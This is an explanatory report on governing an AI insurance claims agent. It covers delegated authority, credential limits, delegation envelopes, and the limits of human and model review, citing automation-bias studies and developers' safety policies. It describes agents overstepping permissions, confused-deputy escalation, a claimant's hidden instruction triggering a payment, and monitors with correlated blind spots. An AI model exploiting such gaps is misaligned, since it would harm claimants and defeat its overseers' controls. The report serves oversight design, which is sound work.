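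| Tools | Can pay a claim or pass it to a handler; cannot refuse a claim or change bank details | The software that connects the agent to its tools |
| Spending | $2,000 a claim and $200,000 an hour | The payments system |
| Expiry | Each credential lasts five minutes; the authority itself ends after six months unless the approver renews it | The login and payments systems |

The separate account keeps the records usable. If the agent logged in as a handler, the records would show her making 2,000 payments a day, and nobody could tell which were hers. The insurer also could not block the agent's access without blocking hers. Ibrahim and Li want software to check every action against the agent's identity and the authority delegated to it.

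A credential is the digital proof of identity that a program presents with each request. Many systems use OAuth, a standard that lets one application act for a user without knowing the user's password. The application presents a token, which lists the kinds of action it may take and when the token expires. Ibrahim and Li point out that a token's contents stay fixed after a server issues it. A one-hour token could therefore keep working after the insurer withdrew the agent's authority, unless the payments system also checked whether that authority was still in force. At 250 claims an hour, that would let up to 250 more payments through, compared with about 21 for a five-minute token.

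Bucci and Lu note that a credential such as a token may also permit a class of actions without recording the purpose or conditions. A token that permits "payments" does not contain the approver's condition that the agent may pay only where nobody disputes the policy wording. That condition is enforced only if someone builds a separate check for it. Bucci and Lu add that when software cannot complete a check, it should block the action. For example, if the payments system loses contact with the record of the agent's limits, it should hold the claimant's payment.

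The hourly limit guards against a fault that repeats. If payments average $600, the agent pays out about $150,000 in a normal hour. If it started paying $2,000 on every claim, it would reach the $200,000 limit after 100 payments. With only a limit on each claim, it could make 2,000 such payments before the end of the day.

An agent should also never hold more authority than the person who granted it. A supervisor who may approve claims of up to $1,000 cannot give an agent a limit of $2,000. But a limit on each claim does not cap the total paid out. A handler who may pay $2,000 a claim and settles 40 claims a day can pay out at most $80,000 a day. An agent with the same limit could settle 2,000 claims a day and pay out $4 million. The person who grants the authority therefore needs authority over the daily total as well.

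### When one agent hands work to another

The claims agent might ask another agent to assess photographs of the damage. Lending that agent the claims agent's token is the easiest way to give it access, but would also let it make payments when it only needs to look at pictures. Security engineers want authority to narrow at each handover, a practice they call attenuation. The photograph agent should receive access only to the pictures in one claim, for a few minutes.

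Authority can also grow when no agent delegates too much. Say the insurer has a payments agent that serves every department and may pay up to $50,000. If it acts on any request from another agent, the claims agent can get a $10,000 payment made by requesting it. Engineers call a program that others can misuse in this way a "confused deputy". The payments agent should instead apply the lowest limit in the chain, which is $2,000. To do so, it needs a record of who started the request and with what authority. Bucci and Lu warn that these details often reach the next system incomplete, and that it may then allow more than the original grantor intended.

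Delegation can also multiply a budget. A claims agent with $10,000 to spend on emergency repairs might split the work among five helper agents and tell each that it can spend $10,000. No helper has more authority than the claims agent, but together they can spend $50,000. To prevent this, the payments system needs to keep a single running total for all of them.

According to Ibrahim and Li, OAuth handles chains of delegation badly because each handover needs another token nested inside the last. They propose that software check every request against a live map of who has delegated what to whom. An employee could then let an agent read her email only while the agent runs inside the company network. Their evidence is mathematical proofs and speed tests on large synthetic examples, so it does not show how well a company would keep the map up to date.

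### The delegation envelope

Fixed limits treat a $150 claim and a $1,900 claim alike, although a mistake on the larger one costs far more. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) propose a "delegation envelope", a boundary that becomes stricter as the stakes rise. The agent acts inside the envelope and asks at the boundary. Outside it, the agent either passes the matter to someone with authority or does nothing. In their example, an AI travel agent may hold a domestic fare that costs up to $200 more than the original. It asks when the increase is close to $200, and it must not change an international trip without approval.

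In its simplest form, the envelope contains every action that meets four conditions. Often, though, software can only estimate whether a condition holds, so Armesto and Kolb also give a version with probabilities:

D = { a ∈ A : Pr[σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) | h, K] ≥ α(R(a)) }

In words, the agent may take an action if the probability that the action meets all four conditions is at least the minimum set for its severity. The symbol ∈ means "belongs to", ∧ means "and", and the vertical bar means "given".

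| Symbol | Meaning | For the claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| D | The envelope: the actions the agent may take by itself | Payments it may make without asking |
| a | A proposed action, including who acts, on what, with which tool and when | Paying $150 for a broken window |
| A | All the actions available to the agent | Paying, asking, passing to a handler |
| K | The written rules on the task, evidence, method and authority | The insurer's rules for the agent |
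| h | What has happened so far in the task | The letter, the photographs, the agent's searches |
| σ(a) | The action fits the task | The payment matches what the policy owes |
| ε(a) | The action rests on permitted evidence | The agent used the current policy wording |
| π(a) | The agent followed the permitted method | The fraud check ran before the payment |
| ι(a) | The agent has the authority to act | The amount is within $2,000 and the authority has not expired |
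| Pr | Probability | The chance that all four conditions hold |
| R(a) | The severity of the action | The amount claimed |
| α | The lowest acceptable probability, which never falls as severity rises | See below |

Armesto and Kolb leave the choice of α to the deployer. One way to choose it is to decide how much expected harm the insurer will accept on each claim. If the agent never pays more than the amount claimed, neither side can lose more than R on a wrong payment, so the expected harm is at most (1 − Pr) × R. An insurer that accepts $2 a claim would set

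α(R) = 1 − 2/R

for claims above $2. Over 44,000 claims a month, that allows expected harm of up to $88,000.

Suppose ordinary software has confirmed the evidence, method and authority for two claims, and the only doubt is whether the amounts are right. Each amount has an estimated 99% probability of being correct.

| Claim | Probability required | Estimated probability | Expected harm, at most | Result |
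|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | 98.67% | 99% | $1.50 | The agent pays |
| $1,900 | 99.89% | 99% | $19 | The agent asks |

The formula separates actions inside the envelope from all others but does not define how wide the boundary is, so the insurer has to add a rule. The insurer could place a claim at the boundary when the only doubt is about the amount, as with the $1,900 claim. A $2,100 claim is outside the envelope because it breaks the spending rule, however confident the agent is. At the boundary, the agent can ask for information instead of permission. If a receipt is illegible, a clearer copy from the claimant might raise the probability above 99.89%, and the agent could then pay.

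R measures severity by the amount claimed. If it used the amount paid, an agent that wrongly offered $150 on a $1,900 claim would face the easier test.

The larger difficulty is that the 99% may be badly wrong if it comes from asking a language model, so the insurer would have to check it against past claims. To show with 95% confidence that the agent errs on no more than 0.11% of the large claims it rates as safe, the insurer would need about 2,850 such claims without a mistake. Until it has that many, it should send large claims to handlers or lower the spending limit.

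Asking can also overload handlers. If one claim in ten falls at the boundary, they get 200 questions a day on top of the 200 refusals they already decide, and they may stop reading carefully. Armesto and Kolb therefore suggest measuring both how often an agent acts without authority and how often it asks unnecessarily. On the first measure alone, an agent that always asks would get a perfect score despite being useless.

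They add a condition for sequences of actions, because steps that are harmless on their own may be forbidden in combination. For instance, a firm may let an employee draft or approve payments, but not draft and approve the same one. The insurer could use such a rule to catch a claimant who splits $9,500 of damage into five claims of $1,900.

Nobody has shown that the envelope works better than a plain list of limits. Armesto and Kolb present it as a conceptual framework and report no new experiments. Both are executives at a software company, and they cite its products to illustrate the approach, not as evidence for it. The idea is still useful to an approver, because using it requires someone to write down which mistakes matter most and how sure the agent must be before it risks them.

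### Adjusting authority as evidence changes

An envelope stays the same until someone changes the rules or the estimates behind it. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, published in June, would instead use Bayesian statistics to adjust an AI system's authority as evidence comes in. The organisation combines the AI's recommendation with one from a process it has already validated:

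u_exec = α(g) × u_AI + (1 − α(g)) × u_ref

Here u_AI is the AI's recommendation, u_ref is the recommendation from the validated process, u_exec is what the organisation does, and g is the setting the organisation chooses. Dixon's α is a weight between 0 and 1, not a minimum probability as in the envelope. When α is 0 the organisation ignores the AI, and when α is 1 it follows the AI completely.

If the agent values some storm damage at $1,900, the insurer's older rule-based software values it at $1,500, and α, the weight on the agent's figure, is 0.25, the insurer pays $1,600. As evidence builds up that the agent's valuations are good, α rises and the payment moves towards the agent's figure. Dixon bases α mainly on the agent's record and the risk of the decision, and the agent cannot raise it by reporting high confidence. The same principle would also improve the estimates behind an envelope.

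Averaging makes sense for valuations and investment portfolios, but not for yes-or-no questions. If the agent classifies the damage as covered and the older software doesn't, a weight of 0.5 produces a payment of $950, which is wrong whether or not the policy covers the damage. For coverage, the insurer would do better to vary which claims the agent may decide.

Dixon compared this method with five simpler ones in simulations and in a replay of historical market data. Dixon's method scored highest when the AI's quality was fragile, improving or high, but a method that quickly fell back on the validated process did better when the AI was persistently poor. The scoring somewhat favoured Dixon's method because it used the same objective that the method is designed to maximise. Nobody has published a test of either this method or the envelope in a working organisation.

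An insurer can get some of the benefit without the mathematics by releasing an agent's capabilities in steps, as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of UK regulators, has suggested. The forum's reason is that agents act faster than current governance can review them. The claims agent could start with a limit of $500 and move to $2,000 after three good months. Software can safely lower the limit by itself when errors rise, but the approver should decide whether to raise it, because otherwise the agent could end up with powers that nobody approved.

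### Written authority and actual practice

All these methods start from the organisation's written rules, which may not describe how people there make decisions. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) illustrates the problem with an invented consumer goods company. Under the company's pricing policy, a country manager may approve discounts of up to 10%, a regional director must approve larger ones, and those above 25% also need finance's approval.

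In Shariff's illustration, the company has recently promoted someone to regional director, but the sales teams still take difficult cases to her predecessor, whom they trust. Staff approve urgent deals by phone and fill in the form afterwards. The pricing software still lists the predecessor as the approver, so it would block the new director from using the authority the policy gives her. Sales and finance also calculate discounts differently. On a product with a list price of $100 and a usual invoice price of $90, a further $9.50 off is 9.5% by sales' method and 10.6% by finance's, so they disagree about whether the director needs to see it.

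People cope with such confusion because they know whom to call. An agent configured from the software's list of approvers would send large discounts to the predecessor, whom the sales teams trust but who no longer has the authority to approve them. An agent configured from the policy would send them to the new director, whom the sales teams tend to bypass. Similarly, the insurer's manual might let handlers pay any claim up to $2,000, while in practice they all show water damage claims to one experienced colleague first. An agent built from the manual would skip her, and the insurer might not learn how many mistakes she had been catching until losses appeared.

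Shariff proposes measuring the gap between rules and practice by comparing records of past decisions with the emails behind them, mapping whom staff contact, and asking staff whom they would consult. People from the business, technical and governance sides would each have to confirm the result. Shariff plans a pilot but has not yet tested the method. Even an accurate measurement would not show whether the rule or the practice is right. The former director's influence, for example, might reflect good judgement or a way around controls. The approver has to decide whether to change the rule or stop the practice before an agent starts following either.

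### Standards for agent identity

The insurer can define its agent's identity however it likes within its own company, but agents from different companies need common standards to recognise each other. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting agents to tools and data, requires a recent version of OAuth. Ibrahim and Li note that this version strengthens security but does not change how delegation is handled. In the United States, NIST published a concept paper in February 2026 to seek comments on how organisations should identify agents and authorise their actions, an early step that imposes no requirements. Bucci and Lu's work for the Decentralized Identity Foundation is still a draft.

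In Britain, the Mills Review called for an "Agent ID" that would show who is acting, for whom and with what authority. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the review recognised that the UK does not define agent identity. On 19 October the FCA announced plans for a framework for agentic finance, alongside Rusu's speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). The framework will cover agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. Legal 500 reports that the FCA will develop it with industry, other regulators and the leading AI developers.

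The FCA followed this in November with guidance, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). The FCA expects firms to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have and which controls they need "in real time and in stress situations", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. A firm that cannot list its agent's permissions would struggle to show this.

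The guidance also covers customers' own agents. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, firms should work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what consents exist and what the agent may do. If a claimant's personal agent accepts $900 to settle a claim, the insurer needs to know whether the claimant authorised it to settle or only to ask about progress.

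Existing law does not fully answer such questions. UK rules from 2017 require the customer's explicit consent to start a payment. How that applies to an agent acting by itself is an open question, according to Payment Expert (2026). The rule matters most for agents that spend customers' money, whereas the claims agent spends the insurer's. The FCA plans a policy sprint with firms on agents, but for now an insurer has to write its own rules for deciding which outside agents to trust.

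### Mistakes that permissions allow

Permissions cannot stop a wrong decision that falls within them. If the agent pays $1,900 for damage worth $1,500, the payment passes every check, because the agent used its own account, a permitted tool and an amount below the limit. A payment for damage that never happened would pass too, if a claimant's hidden instruction caused the agent to make it. Bucci and Lu acknowledge that a system acting within its authority may still do harm if whoever granted that authority defined it badly. But the insurer bought the agent to exercise judgement, and even a well-defined limit leaves room for it to judge badly.

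Spending limits cap how much an agent can overpay but not how much it can underpay, and they can even make underpayment look like good performance. An agent that may not refuse claims can still offer $20 on a claim for $1,900, which harms the claimant almost as much as a refusal. The insurer could require a handler to decide whenever the agent proposes to pay less than, say, 80% of the amount claimed. That rule would catch the $20 offer, but not an agent that cut 10% from every claim made by people who write poor English.

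## Checking individual actions, by people and by other models

Permissions still allow some wrong payments, so the insurer may want a claims handler to check each payment before it goes out. Suppose a proper check takes three minutes, enough to read the letter, find the policy term and compare the photographs with the amount. Checking 2,000 claims a day would then take 100 hours, the work of 12 or 13 people. One person doing all the checks would have about 14 seconds for each claim.

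In 14 seconds she can see that the amount is below $2,000, which the payments system has already confirmed, but she cannot read the letter. The records would still show that a person approved every payment, and she might take the blame for the wrong ones.

The FSB's June draft gives health insurance claims as an example of decisions that a person might approve every time, because accuracy matters more than speed. Approving each claim would suit an insurer with a few large claims a day. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the FSB also accepts that people cannot practically watch every decision as agents become more common, since one agent may take hundreds of steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them. AI developers have the same difficulty with their own agents and review only part of what those agents do.

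### When a check is worth its cost

A check pays for itself if

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of the check

Suppose the agent gets 0.5% of payments wrong, each wrong payment costs $2,000, and each check takes three minutes of a handler's time, which costs $4. Without checks, the insurer expects to lose $10 a claim to errors. Checking breaks even if handlers catch 40% of the errors. If they catch 60%, each $4 check saves $6 on average. If they catch only 20%, it saves $2, and the insurer loses $4,000 a day by checking 2,000 claims.

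| Claims checked | Error rate | Share caught | Loss per error | Saving per check | Worth $4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5% | 60% | $2,000 | $6 | Yes |
| All | 0.5% | 20% | $2,000 | $2 | No |
| All | 0.5% | 60% | $600 | $1.80 | No |
| Riskiest tenth | 2.5% | 20% | $2,000 | $10 | Yes |

The third row uses a more typical loss than the $2,000 maximum. The last row assumes that software can pick out a group of claims that makes up a tenth of the total but contains half of the errors. Even a poor reviewer is then worth paying, and reviewing those 200 claims takes 10 hours, compared with 100 hours for all the claims.

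The rule leaves out false alarms. A handler who mistakenly holds up 1% of correct payments makes about 20 people a day wait for money they are owed. The loss per error should also include what the claimant loses. If the agent pays $1,500 for damage worth $1,900, the insurer is $400 better off, so counting only its own losses would give it a reason not to check for such underpayments.

### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

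The insurer is unlikely to know its handlers' catch rate, and experiments suggest the rate can be very low. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

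| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the study measures how people respond to advice they think comes from AI, and the figures may not apply in a real hospital. Errors were also far more common than they would be for a claims handler. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, compared with only one in 200 of the agent's payments. A handler who has just seen 150 correct payments would have little to remind her to look closely at the next one.

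Wrong AI advice can be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy to significantly below baseline. It adds that people defer more to AI when its answer is harder to verify. Showing them the AI's reasons does not reliably help, and sometimes increases their trust in a wrong answer. Checkable reasons for a decision are therefore useful only if the handler has time to check them.

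Effort and attitude also affect whether people correct an AI's mistakes. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work or when they viewed AI favourably. If approving a payment takes one click and querying it means filling in a form, the insurer should expect few queries.

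Trials with language models have had similar results. In a 2025 preprint on automation bias, Qazi and colleagues had 44 physicians in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. They randomly split the physicians into two groups and put deliberate errors in one group's advice on three of the cases. That group scored about 73%, compared with about 85% for the group whose advice had no planted errors.

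*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's list of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased output greatly reduced the benefit. People can also fail to use good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well by itself.

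None of these studies measured how often claims handlers catch an AI's mistakes, but they do raise a problem with leaving refusals to people. If a handler sees the agent's recommendation to refuse a claim, along with a fluent reason, she may agree as readily as the radiologists did, and the agent would in effect be refusing claims. The insurer could have her record her own decision before she sees the agent's. If that took ten minutes a claim, 200 proposed refusals a day would need more than four full-time handlers, but they would be making the decisions themselves.

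### Ben Green's criticism of oversight policies

Many rules for AI rely on a person to catch its mistakes. Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies in a 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. They cannot reliably tell good algorithmic advice from bad, and they override good advice as well as bad.

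His second objection is that the policies can do harm even when everyone follows them. A requirement for human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm, because the agency can point to the person who will supposedly correct it. It also moves responsibility from the officials who chose the algorithm to the front-line staff who use it.

Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and then to show evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public could review the justification and the evidence before the agency went ahead. A strict demand for evidence could, however, rule out checks that are weak but still useful. A reviewer who catches only one error in five is worth having if each error could put someone in hospital. Still, Green's proposal would require the agency to find out how many errors its reviewer catches, if any,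 which most of the policies he criticises do not require.

The insurer can find out as it did in its trial, by planting known errors, this time in the daily review queue. Software would stop those payments from going out. Five errors a day would give about 110 a month. If handlers caught 66 of them, or 60%, the true catch rate would probably lie between about 50% and 70%, above the break-even rate of 40%. The FSB draft also advises institutions to assess whether reviewers are effective, reward careful decisions, and investigate anyone who always approves an agent's recommendations.

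### How often people accept permission requests

Coding agents provide the best field data on action approval because they request it so often. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to require users' approval by default before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are harmless, so someone who read every request closely might also approve nearly all of them, and the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless.

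Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

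Anthropic was arguing for a change to its own product, and the testers worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. Developers might take more care with their own files. But a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, so many users evidently do not want to be asked. In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reported that the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and warned against using it to replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

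If claims handlers did no better than the testers, a $4 check would save the insurer $1.36. At the rate for long sessions, it would save 50 cents. A handler who spends three minutes on each claim reaches her fiftieth after two and a half hours, so she would spend most of her day in the range where the testers did worst.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. Some of them must have changed their minds rather than found a mistake by Claude, but the rejections show that people read plans. Users are asked to approve plans less often than commands, and they usually have an opinion about a plan.

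An organisation can ask people to approve fewer, broader decisions. The Asian Banker describes a bank whose fraud systems monitor more than 80 million signals a day. An agent proposes new fraud-detection rules, and the bank's analysts approve each rule before it takes effect instead of approving individual signals. At the insurer, an experienced handler could review the agent's written interpretation of the exclusion for gradual water damage. An hour spent on that review might prevent more errors than an hour spent checking 20 water damage claims, provided the agent follows the interpretation.

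### What happened to review in software

Software firms have gone furthest in letting AI do work that people then check. A developer who wants to change a program usually submits a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it joins the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

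The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then AI had written about 90% of the changes. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an automated AI reviewer | about 19% | about 84% |
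| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

People were reviewing more code than before, but the median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Because the total number of changes had tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Within the same month, a change written by AI was no less likely to get a human review than one written by a person, so the extra volume seems to have made human review less likely for all changes.

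Reducing review did no obvious damage. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the earlier human review may have caught little, or the damage may not have appeared yet. He and colleagues point out that their measures miss outages, defects that nobody has reversed, and code that will be hard to maintain. The results rule out a sudden drop in quality, but not a slow one. They also come from a single company that was unusually keen on AI.

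A wider sample shows a smaller change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period. People reviewed about 80% of code changes with no sign of AI, and this rate held steady throughout. The rate for AI changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after the researchers adjusted for who contributed the changes. For contributors who operate fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% before agents came into use.

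Which contributors get the least scrutiny may matter more than how much scrutiny contributors get on average. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes to open-source projects made by a person working with AI closed without explicit review. Among the AI-assisted changes, people with little stake in the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members. The pattern was reversed for changes made without AI.

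### A million lines and one engineer

In May 2026, the engineer Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines and that the work took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Anthropic owns Bun, employs Sumner, and makes the Claude model he used, which it had not yet released, so the company had an interest in the project's success.

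The new version added just over a million lines. Sumner would have had to read about three lines a second for eight hours a day to finish them in those 11 days. He supervised the process instead. Two more copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code, with instructions to look for reasons it was wrong. Sumner read samples of the output, and when he found a recurring mistake, he changed the instructions that had produced it. He accepted the code into the main version once it had passed Bun's entire test suite, which makes more than a million checks on some platforms. He did not yet consider it ready for release.

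By July, users and developers had found 19 faults that the old version did not have, and Bun's team had fixed them all. That is a good result for a change of that size, though the count includes only faults noticed within two months.

The example supports replacing human review of each action with other checks, but under conditions the claims agent does not meet. Bun already had a working version that defined correct behaviour, and its tests did not depend on the programming language, so a mistake in the translation would usually make a test fail. No existing program gives the right payment for each new claim, so an insurer that wanted comparable tests would have to build them from claims that experienced handlers had already decided.

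### The disputed rule at Amazon

Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure that stopped customers from checking out. The Financial Times reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, planned to require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for changes made with AI (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). In internal documents obtained by CNBC, Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical systems (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). The Financial Times also reported that someone had deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes from a document prepared for a meeting about the incidents.

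Amazon denies introducing any new approval requirement. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. It is unclear from the public record whether the requirement ever existed, so citing it as an established policy would be unjustified.

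If Amazon's account is right, the incident is an example of automation bias, because a person could have rejected the AI's advice but acted on it. A second, more senior person might have recognised that the wiki page was out of date. But senior engineers have limited time, and if a rule sent them every AI-assisted change, they would soon approve changes without reading them. The rule would be more useful if it covered only changes that could take down the checkout.

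### Using one model to check another

Since people are slow and tire easily, many organisations have a second model check the first one's work. A model can read all 2,000 claims a day without tiring. At the insurer's error rate of 0.5% and loss of $2,000 per error, a check that costs 10 cents per claim pays for itself if it catches 1% of the errors.

However, two checkers give much less protection than they seem to if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses a share q of the wrong payments, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that knowing what one checker missed tells you nothing about the other, and a correlation of 1 means that they always miss the same payments. The share that gets past both is

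q² + ρ × q × (1 − q)

At a 0.5% error rate the agent makes 220 wrong payments a month. The table shows what happens if each checker misses 10% of them.

| Correlation | Share missed by both | Wrong payments a month that get past both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2 |
| 0.21 | 2.9% | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 12 |
| 1 | 10% | 22 |

The second row uses a measured correlation. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared the errors of ten language models judging other models' answers and found an average correlation of 0.21 between pairs. The ten models provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide less information than five independent ones, so the insurer would gain little from adding a sixth or seventh model. The figure comes from judging text, and the correlation for insurance claims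 could be higher or lower.

Choosing better models does not remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models that were individually accurate, and between models that had the same developer or underlying design. An insurer that buys the best model for its agent and the same developer's second-best as the checker may therefore have chosen two models that make many of the same mistakes.

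Even a different kind of model may make the same errors as the model it checks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two commercial "decision models", a separate kind of model that can also mark work against a rubric. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when set to put in more effort. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was similar training, instructions that left too much unstated, or cases on which human markers also disagreed.

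People and models can also miss the same dangerous actions. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Testers caught only 6 of those (about 5%), compared with about 15% of the ones the check had blocked. Adding a person to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring the overlap on a small set of examples with trusted answers. The insurer could collect 100 past payments it knows were wrong and give them to both checkers. If each checker misses ten and their errors are independent, they would share about one miss. Five or six shared misses would mean a correlation of around 0.5, and the insurer should look for a different second checker.

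The best second check often uses different information from the first. A misleading letter could mislead both of two language models that read it. It cannot affect ordinary software that only compares the claimant's bank account with those on earlier claims, or looks for the same photograph in two files. However, such software will not detect that the agent has misread a policy.

### Where to put the reviewer

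A checking model is most useful for deciding which claims a person should see. Suppose that, among 2,000 claims a day, it flags 9 of the 10 wrong payments and 1% of the correct ones. A handler would receive about 29 claims, nearly a third of them wrong, and could spend 15 minutes on each within a working day. A person checking all 2,000 would have 14 seconds for each. The handler would also find errors often enough to keep expecting them. The insurer would have to confirm both assumed rates on its own claims, since a model that flagged 10% of correct payments would send her about 200 false alarms a day.

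This arrangement leaves one wrong payment a day that the model does not flag and the handler never sees. A handler could also spend an hour a day checking 20 unflagged claims chosen at random. That sample is too small to catch the occasional error. But if both the agent and its checker mishandled a new type of claim, making 5% of unflagged payments wrong, the sample would contain about one wrong payment a day, and a careful handler would probably notice the problem within a week or two.

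## How AI developers approve their own models

Before the insurer can test its claims agent, a developer has to decide that the model inside it is fit to sell. Like the system card, that decision mainly concerns catastrophic dangers, not how well the model settles claims. The developer generally makes the decision itself, under a policy it wrote, and it hopes to earn money from the model.

### Which capabilities call for safeguards

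These policies set thresholds, which are levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability to speed up AI research itself. A model can reach a High or Critical level in each area. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, because a model that can break into well-defended systems is dangerous even if only employees use it.

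The framework covers only "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the claims agent wrongly refused every claim for a year, claimants would lose at most about $1.1 billion, far below that threshold.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. Another covers models that organisations rely on so heavily that the models could carry out serious sabotage. The last covers models that could replace top research teams or greatly speed up their work. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it relies on written arguments about risk. That is more honest than inventing a precise pass mark, but it gives the company more room to decide that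 a model has not crossed a threshold.

Even the most measurable threshold depends on judgement. Anthropic would treat the research threshold as crossed if AI progress ran at double its earlier pace and automation plausibly explained much of the increase, so someone has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic disclosed in a November stock-market filing that it may soon meet its definition of dramatically accelerated progress.

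Google DeepMind uses a similar scheme. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a "critical capability level" needs a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for its planned use. The company reviews the case before an outside launch. For models at the most advanced levels of AI research ability, it also reviews one before large-scale internal use. Google DeepMind may have changed the details since.

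### Who writes, advises and decides

Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts draft a risk report on the models it sells and on some that only its staff use. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, and trusted outsiders usually comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. The policy does not specify what happens if the two disagree.

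The board hears about the decision afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic. Both must approve the decision in only one situation, when Anthropic believes that the AI industry as a whole is creating high risk and justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk.

At OpenAI, staff prepare one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group reviews both, assesses the remaining risk and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The group consists of leaders from different parts of the company.

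| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the evidence | In-house experts | In-house teams |
| Who advises | Other staff, and usually some trusted outsiders | The Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's leadership, which may reject the advice |
| What the board does | Hears afterwards; must approve in one situation | A committee oversees the decisions |
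| What outsiders may do | Publish criticism of a risk report | Contribute expertise and test results |

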